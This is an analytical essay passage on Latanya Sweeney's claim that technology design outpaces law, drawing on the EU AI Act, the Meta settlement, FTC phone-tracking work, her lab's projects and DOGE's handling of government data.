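The clearest case against Sweeney is the EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, began to apply on 2 December, as the European Commission (2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, through an amendment that came into force in July. Elected bodies thus banned a harmful product instead of adjusting the law to suit it. Four months from amendment to application is quick even by the industry's standards, but the apps had been on sale for years before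 anyone drafted the amendment. The ban's effect will depend on enforcement, which has barely begun.

The same amendment also contains the example that best fits Sweeney's argument, a delay to the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. These duties include managing risks, keeping records and providing for human oversight. The first of them were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the amendment came into force six days earlier and postponed them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

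Many of the high-risk uses are in the fields that Sweeney's course description lists. For another sixteen months, companies selling hiring software in Europe will decide for themselves much of what the Act would have required of them, though they must still obey the EU's existing laws on data protection and discrimination. This delay is an example of the mismatch in speed that Sweeney describes, because by the time it ends more employers will have bought such systems and built their procedures around them, which will make changes more expensive.

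The delay does not establish the strong claim that design overrides law. The duties had never applied, so no product overrode them, and legislators voted for the delay. Still, when a legislature postpones rules because companies and regulators are not ready for them, its timetable depends on the state of the industry.

The third case is from the US, where Meta agreed on 26 August 2026 to pay nearly $18 billion to settle a lawsuit by dozens of state attorneys general. They accused it of endangering children and teenagers with addictive platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Meta also agreed to change design features that encourage heavy use or unhealthy comparison with others, and to lock young users out from midnight to 6 a.m. Pazzanese (2026), in *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?*, interviewed two specialists about the settlement. Christian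 Sandvig, who studies the ethics of information technology, thought the evidence supported the lockout well, because lost sleep is a major effect of these apps. He said it would work only if the platforms could tell which accounts belonged to children, and he saw serious problems elsewhere in the agreement.

This counts against the strong claim, because public officials forced a very large company to change the design of a successful product. Most US states elect their attorneys general, so the officials who negotiated the lockout had more democratic authority than the feed's designers. The legal scholar Leah Plunkett told Pazzanese that the settlement was a warning to AI companies, and that they could have to pay trillions for the same conduct.

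Sweeney could reply that Instagram was almost sixteen years old by then and a generation of teenagers had grown up under the old design. She could also point out that this was a settlement. No court ruled that the law required the changes, and no legislature wrote a general rule, so the terms bind only Meta, and its competitors can keep similar features until someone sues them. Plunkett herself said the federal government had failed to produce comprehensive reform. On balance, the case shows that law can change a design, but at great expense and after much of the harm has been done, which is close to Sweeney's more moderate view.

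### Designing around the law

The legal scholar Tim Wu (2003) argues in *When Code Isn't Law* that companies often put rules into software to avoid regulation, whereas Lessig had treated code as a regulator in its own right. A group that dislikes a law can lobby to change it, or can design a product that avoids it, much as a tax adviser arranges a client's affairs to avoid a tax. Designing around a law makes sense only if the law has force, because nobody would build an awkward product to avoid a rule they could safely ignore.

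Wu's main example is music sharing. Copyright law had relied on the fact that large-scale copying required companies, which copyright owners could sue. Napster, the first big file-sharing service, kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers, and court orders in 2001 led to its closure. In response to the legal threat, later networks such as Kazaa spread the index across users' own machines, so there was no central list for a court to shut down. The courts adapted in 2005, two years after Wu's article, when the US Supreme Court held in the Grokster case that a company that encourages people to infringe copyright can be liable for their infringement.

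Most of Sweeney's cases involve designers who overlook the law, while Wu describes designers who study it closely. AI developers do some of both. When an AI model's constitution forbids helping with crimes, legislators determine part of its content because they decide what counts as a crime. Developers set the other rules themselves, such as how blunt a chatbot should be or which legal but dangerous questions it will answer.

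Wu's example also helps explain when legislators can still overrule a design. Meta is a single company with assets and a legal department, and a court can hold it to an agreement. The same is true of a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, which lets anyone download the model and run it at home. Under the EU's ban, regulators can act against a business that sells a nudification app. They can do much less about someone who has altered a downloaded image model in private, although police can still prosecute that person for what they make with it.

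A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so the decision is practically irreversible. If any case in AI supports Sweeney's strong claim, it is probably this one, because legislators who want to influence the decision have to act before the release.

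## What does Sweeney want done, and why put technologists in government?

### Tracking shoppers by their phones

Sweeney's best case for putting technologists in government comes from her months at the FTC. In February 2014, the agency held a public seminar on shops that tracked customers through their phones' Wi-Fi signals, and Sweeney demonstrated the tracking live. Kerr (2014) reported in *Stores can see where you go by tracking your phone* that shops said the information was anonymous.

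A phone searching for Wi-Fi broadcast its MAC address, an identifying number fixed in the hardware. Sweeney explained in WFAE's *How Retailers Use Smartphones To Track Shoppers In The Store* (2014) that sensors in the shop could locate the phone to within a few feet. Because the number never changed, the shop could recognize the same phone a week later or at another branch, with no notice to the owner on the phone's screen.

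A MAC address identifies a phone, and a customer who signed in to a commercial Wi-Fi network could link it to a name. Ashkan Soltani, who succeeded Sweeney, explained on the FTC's technology blog in 2015 why the usual precaution, hashing the address into a scrambled string, did little good. Nomi, a company that had logged about nine million devices in nine months, hashed each address this way. The same address always produced the same string, so the string identified the phone just as permanently, and free lookup tables could often recover the original address almost at once. The Massachusetts insurance commission had made a similar mistake with birth dates.

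US privacy regulation relies heavily on telling people about a practice and letting them choose, so the policy debate was between opt-in and opt-out. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comments after February 2014 Workshop on Mobile Device Tracking* (2014) argued for opt-in, with exceptions for preventing theft and for short-term analysis of how shoppers moved. Tracking companies that followed the industry's code used opt-out, which required a shopper to learn that the tracking existed, find the phone's MAC address and type it into a website. The sensors still collected the phone's signal afterwards, and the company processed the opt-out before storing the data.

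Opt-out also depended on the permanent number people objected to, because a company had to recognize a phone to leave it out of its records. Opt-in had a milder problem, because Wi-Fi signals pass through walls, so a sensor could pick up people on the pavement before anyone had asked their permission.

Both options assumed that the phone would keep broadcasting. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted Sweeney's suggestion that phones instead wait for the signals that networks send out, so that a phone could list nearby networks without giving them a list of passing phones. This went further than Apple's later step of changing the identifier, because the phone would no longer broadcast its presence while searching. Soltani also proposed that shops' sensors signal their presence so that a phone could warn its owner, and that companies vary the scrambling over time so that one month's records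 would not match the previous month's.

Changing the phone protects people who have never heard of the tracking, and it requires cooperation from a few manufacturers instead of thousands of shops. The lawyers' two options had neither advantage. This is a strong argument for including someone who understands the device while regulators are still deciding what to ask.

It is a weaker argument for employing that person in government. Seth Schoen, a technologist at the digital rights group EFF, also called the tracking an unintended consequence of Wi-Fi that someone should fix. Apple announced identifiers that change in June 2014, but there is no public evidence that Sweeney's suggestions prompted this. A year later, Soltani still thought such features had limited effect. Sweeney could not have ordered the change, and even her posts on the agency's blog gave her own views, not the commission's.

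The FTC did act against Nomi, which settled in 2015 after failing to honour its promise of an opt-out. According to Perkins Coie's *FTC Ramps Up Scrutiny of Retail Location Analytics*, two commissioners dissented because they feared the case would discourage companies from offering opt-outs. The case rested on the broken promise, so the FTC would have found it harder to act against a company that tracked the same phones but promised nothing.

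### Experiments and "helping the helpers"

Sweeney returned to Harvard believing that she could teach students to find such problems. In a course students call the "save the world" class, they take five real problems a year, run an experiment on each, and press journalists, officials and companies to act on the results. She told Harvard Kennedy School that the experiments are "not rocket science". But each year she was leaving more good problems untouched, so in 2021 she founded the Public Interest Tech Lab to spread the method to other universities. The lab publishes investigation plans that outsiders can follow, lends researchers tools and data, and helps people start companies.

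Sweeney says that her students' experiments have changed laws and business practices. One example is the federal agencies' reported response to the machine-written comments. However, most of the voter registration websites were still unrepaired in 2021. An experiment can show officials a problem at little expense, but it can't make them pay to fix it.

At Dartmouth in January 2026, Sweeney called her strategy "helping the helpers". Citizens draw attention to a clash between technology and society so that it leads to a solution or at least some improvement. The helpers are presumably people with the means to act, such as regulators, reporters and engineers. According to The Dartmouth Review, she put most weight on drawing attention, which needs only curiosity and some public spirit. That makes the strategy easy to take part in, but it succeeds only if someone with power responds. Nobody seems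 to have tested it under that name in a published case.

Sweeney held her Harvard chair until 2026, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Latanya Sweeney*. She has since turned the lab into an independent nonprofit, the Techizen Institute, and works increasingly on AI.

### A warranty for social effects

Experiments usually find a problem after the product is on sale. To address problems during design, Sweeney teaches "stakeholder design", a process in which a company works out whom a product might harm and then makes a promise to society about it. She compared the promise to a product warranty. A bed manufacturer, for instance, might guarantee that sleep data never leaves the house.

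The Nomi case suggests that such a promise could have legal force in the US without a new statute, because the FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers. It also shows a weakness of voluntary schemes, which is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Sweeney said in 2021 that warranties "might be what a regulatory space might look like". Requiring them by law would deal with that weakness. Lawmakers would still have to decide who could enforce the promise, because an ordinary warranty protects the buyer, and the people whose names triggered arrest ads hadn't bought anything.

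No company appears to have sold a product with a warranty of this type.

### VoteFlare, MyDataCan and the Facebook archive

The lab has also built its own tools. One of them, VoteFlare, grew out of a student project in Sweeney's spring 2020 course, according to The Harvard Crimson (2020). Voters sign up, and the service checks official election data and texts, calls or emails them if their registration or absentee ballot status changes. It began in Georgia in December 2020, before two Senate runoffs. Dhruv Gupta, who worked on it, said in Axios' *New tool watches for voter purges ahead of Georgia runoffs* (2020) that voters in both parties distrusted the state's election officials, though for different reasons.

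The lab used VoteFlare again in the 2022 Texas primary and planned to offer it nationwide before that year's midterms. Sweeney called it "very effective" because users in Georgia wrote that it relieved their anxiety. Their messages suggest that VoteFlare reassured them, but don't show that it protected them. The lab does not seem to have published how many people signed up or whether an alert ever caught a false change in time. VoteFlare also does not fix the weak website. It spares voters the repeated checking that election officials had recommended, but an alert is useful only if the voter can correct the record before voting.

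MyDataCan, a more ambitious project, lets people keep using their apps while a copy of the data each app collects also goes into a personal store they control. Sweeney hoped this would change how companies deal with personal data, and said in 2021 that the year-old project had "a lot of traction". In April 2026 the Public Interest Tech Lab featured four apps on the platform, all its own projects, and gave no user numbers. The slow progress isn't surprising, because a company gains little by sending its customers' data elsewhere, and customers who hold a copy still can't stop the company from using the original.

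The evidence of use is better for FBarchive, the lab's collection of internal Facebook documents. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had used her phone to photograph them on a screen. According to GIJN, an anonymous source gave the lab about 20,000 of these images, making up more than 800 documents, in November 2021. Sweeney's team removed the names of ordinary employees and users, wrote a glossary of company jargon and used machine learning to group the documents by topic. The archive opened to the public in October 2023, and anyone with a free account can search it.

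Researchers at the Shorenstein Center used the archive to review all 19 of the internal studies it contains on teenagers' mental health. The think tank New America had already used the collection for *Meta's Missteps* before the archive opened. The documents can show outsiders what a company knew and which changes it considered, the kind of evidence Sweeney lacked when she studied online ads. She asked what "the knobs they could use to change things" are and whether the company tends to use them. However, the method is hard to repeat because it depended on an employee willing to leak.

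### Can buyers choose when every product is the same?

When asked in 2021 how to make large technology companies protect privacy, Sweeney answered "economic alternatives". She said that governments respond slowly to "slow burning problems" such as climate change, and that technology moves too fast to wait for a "policy panacea". She supported better policy but expected the biggest change to come from the market, through new products guaranteed to be fit for society and through people "voting with their wallets".

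This is hard to reconcile with her premise that companies copy a successful design until buyers have no alternative. Sweeney acknowledged the problem in the same interview, speaking of harms that were never part of a market choice because only one product did the job. At Dartmouth she added that a proven business model is very difficult to disrupt.

The phone-tracking case suggests that buyers can still have an effect when they are the people being tracked, can shop elsewhere, and have been told about the tracking. In a survey that Soltani cited, eight in ten shoppers did not want stores to track them by phone, and 43% said tracking would make them less likely to visit a favourite shop. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do, but Nordstrom and Philz Coffee did stop the practice after customers found out and complained.

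Those conditions often don't hold. A voter can't register on another state's website, and a person whose name brings up an arrest ad is not the advertiser's customer. Even where a better product exists, not everybody can afford it. The Center for Democracy & Technology made this point about loyalty schemes, which give discounts only to customers who hand over their purchase history, so those who keep it private pay more.

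Sweeney wants to create the missing alternatives, through MyDataCan and the lab's help for new companies. Law could make that much easier. European data protection law, for example, already gives people the right, in many cases, to a machine-readable copy of data they have supplied to a company. A service like MyDataCan could build on that right without waiting for companies to volunteer. This kind of market remedy needs policy first, so Sweeney's scepticism about policy probably goes too far.

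### Technologists in Washington since 2025

The FTC expanded the kind of work Sweeney had done there. According to Marketplace's *How the FTC’s new technology office will regulate Big Tech* (2023), the agency announced an Office of Technology in early 2023 under its chief technology officer, Stephanie Nguyen, who was soon recruiting. Her team worked on enforcement cases and led studies of AI partnerships and of "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set prices. The agency could compel companies to supply information for these studies. Nguyen has since left, according to Tech Policy Press' *Stephanie T. Nguyen*, and it is unclear how many of the people she hired remain.

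Other technologists work on the government's own systems. Their work also bears on Sweeney's argument, because governments design products too, including the voter registration websites. Two federal teams had specialized in this work since 2014. One was 18F, a group inside the General Services Administration that helped other agencies build and buy software. The Trump administration closed 18F on 1 March 2025 and dismissed its staff. The other was the US Digital Service, which an executive order of 20 January 2025 turned into the US DOGE Service. It became the base of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's campaign to cut federal spending and staff. In February 2025, 21 of the service's employees resigned together and said they would not use their skills to compromise core government systems.

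The administration later began recruiting technologists again, announcing the US Tech Force in December 2025. The program was to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for two-year terms, with large technology companies as partners. Many recruits could expect to look for work at those companies afterwards. This matters more for someone advising a regulator on a possible future employer than for someone repairing a benefits website.

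### Unelected technologists in government

Technologists in government are unelected too. FTC commissioner McSweeny and the agency's chief technologist, Soltani, gave a talk titled *How to Hack Government: Technologists as Policy Makers*. If Sweeney's complaint is that nobody voted for the people who design phones, hiring some of them as officials does not obviously answer it.

The usual reply is that officials answer to the law and to elected superiors, while a company's engineers answer to its managers. That reply fits Sweeney's own post well, since she could explain how a phone worked and suggest changes, but only the commissioners could make decisions.

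DOGE is a much harder test. The president created it by executive order and publicly supported its work, so it had a short chain of command to an elected superior. But it was hard to establish who was in charge. In February 2025, the White House told a court that Elon Musk, DOGE's public face, had no formal authority to make government decisions. About two weeks later, Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE.

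Legal control was also slow. DOGE staff gained access to sensitive systems, including Social Security records. A federal judge in Maryland restricted that access in March 2025, but the Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June while the lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the courts and disclosed that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved. One of them had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to search state voter rolls for evidence to overturn election results. The department did not establish that the group had received any Social Security data. Matching a voter list against a government file is the technique Sweeney had used on Governor Weld.

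So an elected superior is not enough to make technologists accountable. Clear legal limits matter more, and so do records that let a court or Congress step in before the damage is done. The lawsuit did force the government to disclose what had happened, whereas the public learned what Facebook's staff knew largely because an employee photographed her screen. But the government's disclosure came about ten months after the agreement. Sweeney's post let her advise on a rule, and a bad suggestion would still have needed someone else's approval. DOGE staff with direct access to a database could act before anyone had ruled on whether they should, much as a company does when it ships a design.
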